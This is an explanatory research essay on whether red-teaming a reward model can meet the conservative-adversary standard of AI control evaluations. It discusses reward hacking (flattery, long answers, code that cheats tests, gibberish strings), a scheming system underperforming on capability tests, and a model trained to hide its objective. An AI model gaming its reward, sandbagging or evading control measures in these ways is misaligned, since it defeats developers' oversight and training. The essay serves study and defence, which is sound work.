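# Whether red-teaming a reward model can meet the conservative-adversary standard of AI control evaluations

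## Reward models, exploits and red teams

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number that estimates how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method suits tasks such as summarization, where nobody can write a formula for helpfulness but most people can read two summaries and pick the better one. The reward model learns from these choices.

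The reward model's estimate is sometimes wrong, and a policy in training can drift towards answers whose scores are too high. Developers can test for this beforehand by having people or other models search for such answers. This is a form of red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures before anyone relies on a system.

### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the environment usually supplies the reward, such as points in a game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a setting where the environment supplies no reward. Instead, a human overseer says which of two stretches of an agent's behaviour they prefer. The agent's goal is to behave in ways the overseer prefers while requesting as few comparisons as possible.

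In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant from OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked sets of four to nine model-written answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. They built the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which normally predicts words, with one that outputs a number.

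Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual formula for learning from such pairs, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. For each pair, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the person's choice. This raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

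The probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable.

The comparisons also limit how reliable the scores are. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those of others about 70% of the time. The comparisons also cover only the kinds of answer that existing models wrote, so the score for any other kind is an extrapolation. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attribute much of the trouble with reward models to this extrapolation, since answers unlike those in the training data can be poor and still score highly.

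### An overrated answer

This example uses the question "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?" and three possible answers, with invented figures for each answer's reward model score and real quality out of ten.

| Answer | Reward score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A. "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is roughly a third of that at sea level." | 2.0 | 9 |
| B. "Lower than at sea level." | 0.5 | 5 |
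| C. Four confident, well-organised paragraphs concluding that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. | 3.0 | 1 |

The reward model handles A and B well. By the formula above, the 1.5-point gap gives an 82% chance that a person prefers A. The model goes wrong on C, perhaps because people in the training comparisons tended to choose longer answers, so the score came to partly measure length.

The error does little harm while the policy rarely gives C. Suppose that before training it gives A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. Its average score is then about 1.4 and its average quality about 7.4. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and C has the highest score. If the policy ends up giving C 90% of the time and A 10%, the average score doubles to 2.9, so the run looks successful to anyone watching only the score, but the average quality drops to 1.8.

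Answer C is an exploit, meaning an output, or a kind of output, that the reward model scores far above its real quality. The true reward is the quality that the score ought to track. Under a minimal test from Bukharin and colleagues, an attack on a reward model succeeds if the reward model and the true reward rank a pair of answers in opposite orders. C and A pass this test. Because near-identical answers can pass by chance, Bukharin and colleagues add a stricter test for experiments in which they can compute the true reward. The answer must score above the starting model's average while its true reward falls in roughly the bottom few per cent of that model's answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when training a policy raises the score and lowers the true reward, as in the example.

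The example also gives a value for KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the model it started from. For each possible answer, one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 3.9$$

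Answer B's probability has dropped to zero, so it contributes nothing to the divergence. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero, and nearly all of the 3.9 here comes from C, which has become ninety times as likely. Lambert reports that most training of this kind, as of 2026, subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. With a multiplier of 0.5, the trained policy's score falls from 2.9 to about 1.0, below the 1.4 it began with, so moving to C lowers the score. With a multiplier of 0.1, the score falls only to 2.5, so moving to C still raises it well above 1.4.

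### Who knows the true quality

In a real experiment, nobody can look up the true reward, which the invented table lists in its last column. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) defines the true reward as the function developers want to maximise but cannot access. Experimenters have to replace it with some check that is better than the reward model being tested.

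In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and later fell. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a panel of three leading language models from different companies. The three models check each answer against a list of criteria, and a criterion counts as met only if all three agree.

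Identifying an answer as an exploit requires a second grader, and an exploit that both graders wrongly reward will not show up in the results. This is a practical risk. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared their method with one that looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They attribute that method's weaker results on flattery and on cheating in programming tasks to biases the two reward models share because they learned from the same data.

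In the same experiments, Beigi and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on reward scores without a KL penalty or any other safeguard. The model gave in to users who disagreed with a correct answer 68% of the time, up from 34%. In programming tasks, the share of solutions that cheated the visible tests rose from 4% to 57%. The average length of its summaries grew from 142 to 341 tokens (words or pieces of words), while their overlap with reference summaries rose by about one point. This last effect is milder than the other two because the summaries did not become measurably worse.

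### Test suites and language-model judges

Ackermann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of grader that developers use to train policies. The trained reward model, described above, learns its scores from comparisons. A rule-based reward is a fixed check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions on how to mark an answer, sometimes with the correct solution, and its written verdict becomes the reward.

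Test suites are a kind of rule-based reward. A program earns its reward by passing a set of automatic tests, and an exploit is a program that passes without solving the problem, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. Such exploits come from a gap between what the tests check and what the programmer wanted, rather than from an error in a learned estimate. An LLM judge has different weaknesses because it processes the answer as text, and the text can influence its score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a short added phrase, or even a single colon, could earn a high score from such judges regardless of the answer's quality.

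Process reward models do not fit neatly into this division. They are also trained models, but they score each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model gives the whole solution one score. Lambert says steps are usually labelled correct, neutral or incorrect, and notes that a correct step may not lead toward a solution.

A weakness found in a judge or a test suite may not exist in a reward model, and rates of exploitation do not carry over from one grader to another. But the policy's situation is much the same with each grader, since it produces outputs, receives scores, and changes to raise them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), for example, examines which published weaknesses of LLM judges a policy exploits when it trains against a given judge, with the aim of screening judges before training. Reward models pose nearly the same problem. Later sections use evidence about judges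 and test suites where it bears on how a policy finds exploits or what testing before training can miss.

### Red-teaming a chatbot and red-teaming a reward model

The familiar kind of red-teaming targets a chatbot. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the AI company Anthropic gathered 38,961 attempts to draw harmful outputs from its models. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the attacks, using one language model to write questions for the target chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. In both projects, the attacker supplies a prompt and succeeds if the chatbot gives a harmful answer.

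When red-teaming a reward model, the attacker writes the answer, usually to an ordinary prompt from a dataset, and the reward model fails if it scores that answer too high. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues trained an attacking model to produce strings for a leading reward model to score. One string, a jumble of word fragments in several languages, scored 36.50 as an answer to a question about the worst thing in a graduate student's life, while an answer by GPT-5, a capable OpenAI model, scored 28.75. The attacker had to search for such strings, since sequences of randomly drawn tokens averaged −3.42.

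Ordinary testing would not have found these exploits. The reward model ranked first on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, with an overall score of 84.1. For most prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25%. Such a benchmark measures how often a reward model is right about a fixed set of answers, whereas a red team looks for the answers on which it is most wrong, including ones that no test designer would think to write.

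An attacker with white-box access to a model can see its weights, its gradients (how a small change to an input or a weight would change the score), and its activations as it processes an answer. Zhang and colleagues' attack used only the reward model's scores. Updating the policy in a normal training run also requires only the scores of its answers. Beigi and colleagues' method needs white-box access because part of it reads the reward model's activations for signs of an exploit.

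It is harder to tell when an attack has succeeded on a reward model than on a chatbot. A reader can usually recognise an offensive reply on sight, but an exploit must be a poor response that scores high, and confirming that it is poor requires the better check described earlier. The range of admissible attacks also differs. Perez and colleagues kept to well-formed questions because they wanted test cases that real users might type. A policy in training is held to natural language only as far as a KL penalty keeps it there. Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off and also scrambled the attacking model's words by a fixed rule before scoring. Their gibberish therefore proves that the reward model has a flaw, but an ordinary policy might never find it.

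Perez and colleagues write that if no test question draws out a harmful reply, this is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". Testers of a chatbot can try to make their questions resemble those of future users. The largest difference with a reward model is that its testers have to anticipate the answers of a policy that does not exist yet and that the scores under test will shape. Control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if an AI system were trying to defeat them, address a similar difficulty with the conservative-adversary standard, under which a failed attack counts as evidence only if the red team is at least as capable of causing the failure as the real threat.

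If a red team searches a reward model for exploits and finds none, what does that show about the upcoming training run?

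## What the standard requires and why

When a red team finds no exploit, either the reward model has no exploit that matters or the red team wasn't good enough to find one. The red team would report the same result in both cases, so the value of that result depends on how good the red team was.

Researchers who write safety cases have faced the same problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the format to advanced AI from other fields, including six UK industries. Much of the evidence comes from failed attacks, and several groups have proposed conditions that a red team must meet before its failures count as evidence of safety.

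### The condition in control arguments

A control argument holds that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe given the safeguards around it. As Clymer and colleagues describe it, the argument makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that some of the AI systems and their users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing harm. A red team stands in for these attackers, lists the strategies they might use and tries them. If no strategy works, the developer concludes that the real attackers would fail too.

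*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard to systems that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It treats the risk as the product of three probabilities: that the system is able to scheme, that it will scheme if able, and that its scheming will cause an unacceptable outcome. A control argument concerns only the third probability and does not rely on the chance that the system is harmless. In the paper's proposed testing process, a red team proposes attacks on the safeguards, and a judge decides which attacks are fair and what the results show. Deployment can go ahead once the red team has no proposals left that the judge accepts.

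The decision to deploy therefore depends on a red team having run out of attacks to try, so Balesni and colleagues require the red team to be more capable than the AI system at subverting the safeguards. They argue that otherwise the red team's failure would not be strong evidence that the AI system would fail. A test that meets this condition is conservative because it errs towards overstating the danger, and safeguards that stop the more capable red team should also stop the AI system.

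A capable red team must also try to find flaws. Balesni and colleagues point out that finding flaws can delay a deployment, so a red team that wants the deployment to go ahead has a reason to hold back. They suggest tying part of the team's pay to the flaws it finds, with larger rewards for larger flaws, and choosing people who own no stock in the developer. Outsiders such as government institutes could also take part. Balesni and colleagues still regard the right incentives as an open problem.

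### Why the red team may be ahead

Balesni and colleagues offer four reasons why the condition may currently hold:

- The red team can iterate. It learns from a failed attack and tries another, whereas developers will probably catch an AI system that tries and fails in deployment.
- The red team can have knowledge that the system lacks, such as the company's security protocols.
- The red team can use tools that the system lacks, such as a search engine.
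- The red team can get help from AI models that are less capable than the system but that developers trust. This narrows the gap if the system's abilities exceed those of humans.

These advantages come mostly from the red team's situation, which developers can arrange, and they could let a less able red team outperform a more able system. They can also disappear. A system with internet access can use the search engine too, and iteration favours the red team only if the system loses its chance after a failed attempt, whereas a policy in training can try again.

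In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues rely on much the same advantages but expect them to run out eventually. A system capable of superhuman work might also produce superhuman plans for evading safeguards, including plans no red team has considered. They add that the system would also have to spend computing power on its work, so its evasion plans might fall short of its best work. They are unsure how far that argument extends.

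Balesni and colleagues say they know of no strategy for reliably demonstrating that a red team is more capable than the AI system, and they doubt that this condition can hold for sufficiently capable systems. This is a serious gap, because the four reasons make the condition plausible but provide no measurement of it. The obvious test is to let the AI system attack the same safeguards and compare its results with the red team's, but a scheming system would have a motive to underperform.

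### Competitive red teams and compensating advantages

*Safety Cases* sets a weaker condition, requiring the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with the users and AI systems it represents. Clymer and colleagues chose this wording because they expect any red team to miss some ways of causing harm. Their main example is scaffolding, the software around a language model that helps it plan or use tools. A red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task, and someone may invent better scaffolding after the test.

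One proposal is to cover the shortfall with a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the system is far from being able to do the dangerous task. Testers can estimate the margin by setting easier versions of the task. If the system fails at those too, a moderate improvement that the red team did not foresee is unlikely to make it dangerous.

A red team can only be competitive with a specific attacker. Clymer and colleagues say that developers must first identify the likely human attackers and then assess their resources and motivation. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind when they state what a safeguard must achieve. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice similarly requires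 companies that sign it to test their models with methods that match the capabilities of potential misusers.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that outsiders may put much more effort into causing harm with a model than the company's own testers do, so the testers' failure does not show that outsiders would also fail. To compensate, it proposes giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds that make the system easier to attack. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

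Extra knowledge is only a rough substitute for extra effort, because nobody has worked out how much knowledge makes up for a month of effort. Google DeepMind says that red-teaming can show how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but acknowledges that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a well-defined attacker. Its hypothetical developer is worried about novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that red team members are on average more competent than individual novices, competitively resourced and well-incentivized. It hires contractors for their technical record, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors get at least as much access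 and information as a novice would have. They may also take the test requests in any order, starting with the easiest, while a real novice would need answers in the order the project called for.

The condition is easier to satisfy here because each attacker is weak, but the number of attackers also matters. Suppose each of ten red-teamers has a 20% chance of finding a certain weakness, each of a thousand outsiders has a 0.5% chance, and everyone works independently. There is then an 89% chance that at least one red-teamer finds the weakness and a 99% chance that at least one outsider does, even though each red-teamer is forty times as likely to find it as each outsider.

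Clymer and colleagues recognise that many more people can search for weaknesses once a system is public, and that anyone who finds one may share it. The developer they describe therefore keeps its red team searching after release, for months if necessary, and commits to correcting dangerous deployments within a month. As a result, the argument depends less on any one failed search. They also warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

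### The value of a failed search

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the red team's ability matters. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that an exploit exists, and let $d$ be the probability that the red team would find it if it did. Assume also that the red team never reports an exploit that isn't real. After a failed search, the probability that an exploit exists is

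$$P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{failed search}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

The numerator is the probability that an exploit exists and the red team misses it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that no exploit exists.

If 100 of 200 reward models have an exploit, $\pi$ is 0.5. A red team that finds exploits 90% of the time catches 90 of the faulty models and misses ten. It passes those ten along with the 100 models that have no exploit, so the probability that a passed model has an exploit is 10/110, or about 0.09. A red team that finds exploits 30% of the time misses 70 and passes 170, so its failed search only lowers the probability from 0.5 to 70/170, or about 0.41.

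The starting probability matters too, as the table shows.

| Chance that the red team finds an existing exploit | Probability after a failed search, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.86 |

If developers have good reason to expect an exploit, the odds that one exists remain close to even after a red team with a 90% success rate finds nothing. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. A failed search alone could lower the probability from 50% to 0.1% only if the red team would miss no more than about one exploit in a thousand. Most reward model exploits would be nowhere near catastrophic, so developers may reasonably accept a higher risk. But where the stakes are high, red-teaming needs support from other evidence, and the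 AI Security Institute lists it as one of several kinds of evidence.

In practice nobody knows $d$. Suppose developers think their red team is equally likely to have a 90% or a 30% chance of finding an exploit if one exists. A failed search then lowers the probability of an exploit from 50% to 29%. It also raises the probability that they hired the weaker team from 50% to 61%, because weaker teams fail more often. Unless developers have separate evidence of the team's ability, a failed search should therefore make them slightly less confident in the team.

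Balesni and colleagues caution that numerical estimates in safety cases would very likely be miscalibrated with current methods, though they find probabilities helpful for structuring the reasoning. Any estimate of $d$ deserves the same caution. The formula is most useful for identifying which quantity a red team's credentials have to support.

### Finding what the threat would find

That quantity is the chance of finding a particular kind of flaw. General intelligence helps only as far as it raises this chance, and a suitable method or the right information may raise it more.

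*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recounts an example from image recognition. Numerous papers at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 presented defences against adversarial attacks, in which an attacker alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The defences relied on "obfuscated gradients", which leave the attacker without a useful guide to which alterations will work. Within months, Athalye and colleagues had designed better attacks that fully defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh. The attackers in the earlier tests already had white-box access to the classifiers but lacked a suitable method, so their failures showed only that the methods they had tried did not work.

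In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Google DeepMind's paper also describes, one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known biases of reward models, and not to reveal it. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Several identified it, but their success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. That team's failure to find the objective would have been poor evidence that the model was sound, however clever its members were.

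The search method matters even when the search is automated. To learn whether an AI system can perform a dangerous task, testers can train it on human demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues treat failure under reinforcement learning as weaker evidence that the system can't do the task, because this training reinforces whatever successes the system happens to produce and does not directly encourage intelligent exploration.

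Suppose two red teams examine a reward model that may overrate flattery. One team is made up of machine-learning experts who search for strange strings of tokens, and it has a 5% chance of noticing the flattery problem if it exists. The other is made up of ordinary users who compare agreeable wrong answers with blunt correct ones, and it has an 80% chance. If the probability of a flattery problem is 0.5 beforehand, a failed search by the experts lowers it to 0.49, while a failed search by the users lowers it to 0.17. The experts might be far better at finding gibberish that the reward model overrates, but that doesn't help if the policy learns to flatter.

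The red team must also recognise an exploit when it has one. Suppose it produces the overrated answer 90% of the time, but the better check it uses to judge quality identifies the answer as poor in only 60% of those cases. Then $d$ is 54%, and the probability that an exploit exists after a failed search is 0.32, compared with 0.09 if the check were perfect.

### The standard for a reward model

Applying the standard to reward models requires a change in what $\pi$ measures. A reward model scores an enormous range of possible outputs, and it very probably overrates some of them. The mere existence of an exploit is therefore close to certain, and no search will do much to lower its probability. Developers need to know whether the training run they are planning would lead the policy to an exploit. If $\pi$ is the probability of that, the standard becomes:

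*Whatever exploit the training run would reach, the red team would very probably have found that exploit or one as bad.*

In symbols, let $R$ be the event that the planned run would reach an exploit, and let $F$ be the event that the red team finds that exploit or one as bad. The standard is

$$P(F \mid R) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. This conditional probability takes the place of $d$ in the earlier formula. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.5, a failed search leaves at most about a 0.09 chance that the run reaches an exploit.

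The claim is about a specific training run, with a given starting model, set of prompts, training algorithm, length and KL penalty. If developers double the length of the run or relax the penalty, the policy may reach exploits it would not have reached before, and the old search may no longer meet the standard. Safety cases are likewise limited to the setting they describe.

Limiting the claim to exploits that the run would reach also keeps the standard from being too demanding. The red team need not find every string that the reward model overrates. For instance, it could overlook Zhang and colleagues' gibberish if no ordinary policy would produce it.

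An exploit is "as bad" if its true quality is at least as low and its score is high enough that the policy would gain by moving to it. The standard allows such substitutes because a red team that finds one does not report a clean result. But if the red team finds an exploit that involves long answers and developers repair it, the reward model may still overrate flattery, and the policy may still learn to flatter. The probability in the standard therefore has to hold for the repaired reward model, and developers need a new search to support that claim.

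How small $\varepsilon$ should be depends on the starting probability and on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer who can stop a run and return to an earlier version of the policy might accept 0.1, if someone would notice the exploit in time. If the policy's errors are hard to spot or hard to undo, 0.1 is probably too high.

The standard applies whether or not the policy wants to defeat the reward model. Training can lead a policy to an exploit just by reinforcing answers that happen to score well, whereas a control argument concerns a system that deliberately tries to cause harm.

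This version also has the advantage of being testable, since researchers can train the policy and see what it learns. Suppose they have a red team examine 100 reward models and then train a policy against each. If 50 of the runs reach an exploit, and the red team had reported that exploit or one as bad in 45 of those cases, its estimated success rate is 90%. The researchers have to include the reward models in which the red team found problems, without fixing those problems first. Training only against the models that passed would show how many exploits the red team missed, but not how many it would have caught.

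## How a policy searches for exploits

Whether a red team meets the standard depends on which exploits the training run would reach. Training reinforces high-scoring answers whether or not the scores are accurate. Over millions of answers, this amounts to a search for outputs that the reward model overrates, even though no step of the process looks for flaws in the reward model.

### From scores to updates

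Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on scores. Each update takes four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 16, with 32 questions per update.
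2. A grader scores every answer.
3. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which measures how the answer did compared with the rest of its group.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's weights so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages become less likely.

For a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

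$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

Suppose the policy answers the earlier question about Mount Everest eight times. It writes the correct answer A five times, the vague answer B twice and the exploit C once. With the scores from the earlier table, the eight answers have a mean score of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.79. Each copy of A has an advantage of 0.32, each copy of B has −1.58, and C has 1.58. The update reinforces C five times as strongly as each copy of A, although C gives the wrong temperature.

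If all the answers in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. Training can therefore reinforce an exploit directly only if it appears in a group, but one copy is enough to produce a large update. For pass/fail graders, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update scales with $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group pass. In a group of 16, a single pass gives 0.24, about half the maximum of 0.5, which occurs when eight answers pass.

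Some developers remove groups of attempts that all received the same score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that dropping these groups improved final performance, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes a similar filter. With such a filter, if every honest attempt at a task fails, the task affects training only when some attempt passes by using an exploit.

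### The policy's gradient and the reward model's gradient

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, and the gradient it uses is the policy's. The policy normally doesn't follow the reward model's gradient towards the reward model's weak points, although the name can give that impression. The mathematics shows why the reward model's gradient never appears.

Training tries to raise the policy's expected score, which is the score of each possible answer weighted by the probability that the policy writes it:

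$$J(\theta)=\sum_o \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\, r(q,o)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ for the probability that it answers question $q$ with $o$, and $r(q,o)$ for the score. Changing the policy's weights changes how often it writes an answer, but a given answer to a given question keeps the same score. The derivative therefore acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_o \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\; r(q,o)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)$$

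The last factor is the direction to move the policy's weights to make answer $o$ more likely. The score is a number that sets how far to move them in that direction. GRPO replaces the raw score with the advantage, which is also a number. The update is the same whether that number came from a neural network, a test suite or a person.

A red team with white-box access can compute the gradient of the score $r$ with respect to the answer's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the reward model. If the answer has 100 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are about ten million possible single-token replacements. One gradient calculation roughly estimates how each would change the score. An attacker who saw only scores would have to try them individually.

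*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in its tests of process reward models. It uses gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the score, and it also trains policies, which need only the scores. The gradient search finds strings that no ordinary writer would produce, whereas the trained policies write natural language.

A red team with white-box access gets far more information per attempt than the policy, which has to write an exploit, or something close to it, before training on the scores can move it toward that exploit. The extra information helps meet the conservative-adversary standard only if it leads the red team to exploits that the policy could also find.

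### Finding and amplifying a rare exploit

Suppose the starting policy writes a certain exploit once in a million answers. A red team that samples 10,000 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it:

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

A training run that samples 100 million answers would produce the exploit about 100 times even if the policy never changed. Training also makes the exploit more common whenever it scores above the rest of its group. Suppose each update multiplies the exploit's odds (the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't) by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. The odds start at one to a million and become even after

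$$n = \frac{\ln(10^6)}{0.1} \approx 138 \text{ updates.}$$

The exponential has a theoretical basis. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with a KL penalty and pass-or-fail rewards, and finds that each round's policy is the reference policy, usually the starting model, reweighted by an exponential of the reward, which multiplies the odds of rewarded answers. But in that analysis the multiplier always applies to the reference policy's odds, so it does not compound from round to round, and the success rate can settle at a fixed value. The example's steady compounding is closer to a run without a KL penalty, or to one that keeps updating the reference, as DeepSeek did by replacing its reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates.

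The figure of 138 is also too low because it assumes that every update favours the exploit, but an update can directly reinforce only answers in its own batch. Suppose each update uses 25,000 answers, and the exploit's odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.1}$ only when the batch contains it. When the exploit is one answer in a million, only about 2.5% of batches contain it, so it takes 40 updates on average to appear. Reaching even odds takes about 530 updates, or some 13 million answers. The exploit goes from one answer in a million to one in 25,000 in roughly the first 430 updates, and to half of all answers in the remaining hundred.

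*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar slow start from the mathematics of GRPO. In its simplified model with two classes of answer, the growth rate of a behaviour with probability $p$ contains the factor $[p(1-p)]^2$. Halving the probability of a rare behaviour therefore cuts its growth rate to about a quarter, all else equal.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't remove the slow start. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that the average update is the gradient of the success probability multiplied by a factor. With groups of 16, this factor is between about 1.9 and 3.9. The average update towards an exploit therefore stays small while the exploit is so rare that its probability hardly responds to changes in the policy's parameters.

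Real exploits can spread faster or more slowly than in the example. An exploit is often a kind of output, such as long and confident answers, and the policy may already write milder versions. Training that favours slightly longer answers also makes very long ones more likely, so the policy can approach the exploit in small steps without having to produce a one-in-a-million answer by luck. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' runs, the policy reached the maximum score within 100 updates. But an exploit gains little if honest answers to the same question score nearly as high, and training may then make the honest answers more likely first.

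### What a clean sample rules out

A red team that samples answers at random and finds no exploit can still put an upper limit on the exploit's rate. If the rate is $p$, the probability of $N$ clean answers in a row is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The statistical rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of an exploit that hasn't appeared in a sample. If a red team checks 10,000 answers and none contains the exploit, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below three in 10,000. At that rate, a run of 100 million answers would contain 30,000 copies of the exploit. To lower the limit to one expected copy in such a run, the red team would need 300 million answers without the exploit, three times as many as the run itself.

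The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The answers must be independent. If the red team samples 100 answers to each of 100 questions, and the exploit works only on certain questions, the sample is closer to 100 independent tries than to 10,000. The limit is then nearer to 3% than to 0.03%.
- The red team's check must catch every copy. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit rises from $3/N$ to $5/N$.
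- The answers must come from the same source as those in the training run, with the same kinds of question, the same sampling settings and the same policy.

The policy is the hardest of these to hold fixed, because training changes it. In one of their attacks, Zhang and colleagues counted an output as a success if the reward model scored it above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Only 9 of 800 outputs succeeded before training, and all 800 did afterward. A limit based on the untrained model is therefore a poor guide to a model that has gone through hundreds of updates.

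The rule also doesn't apply to a deliberate search. A tester who suspects that the reward model overrates flattery can write ten flattering answers and, within minutes, find an exploit that the policy would write once in a million tries. If all ten fail, the tester has learned something about flattery but can't derive a numerical limit, because the answers weren't random draws from the policy.

### How many attempts each side makes

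The 100 million answers in the example are more than the total for any of the recent training runs that DeepSeek, Xiaomi, and Khatri and colleagues describe in enough detail to count the answers. The table compares these runs with two published attacks on reward models.

| Effort | Answers scored | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run by Khatri and colleagues | about 15 million | 7,400 updates of 2,048 answers |
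| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues | 5.3 million | 10,400 updates of 512 answers |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi | about 750,000 | 25,088 attempts per update, over a timeline of 30 updates |
| Preference stage of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues | up to 205,000 | 400 updates, assuming 512 answers in each |
| Gibberish attack, Zhang and colleagues | 80,000 per pass through the prompts | 8 answers to each of 10,000 prompts |
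| Gradient search, Tiwari and colleagues | 8,000 | 1,000 iterations on 8 solutions |

The top figure assumes the batch size counts answers, as it does in Khatri and colleagues' description of their smaller runs. But in one place they give the batch size as 2,048 prompts, and with 16 answers per prompt, the total would be about 240 million.

If the policy did not change during a run, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear about 15 times in 15 million answers and about five times in 5.3 million. The chance that it appears at all is 53% in 750,000 answers and 18% in 205,000. The example's conclusion therefore holds for the two largest runs but not necessarily for the others. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear in any of the runs.

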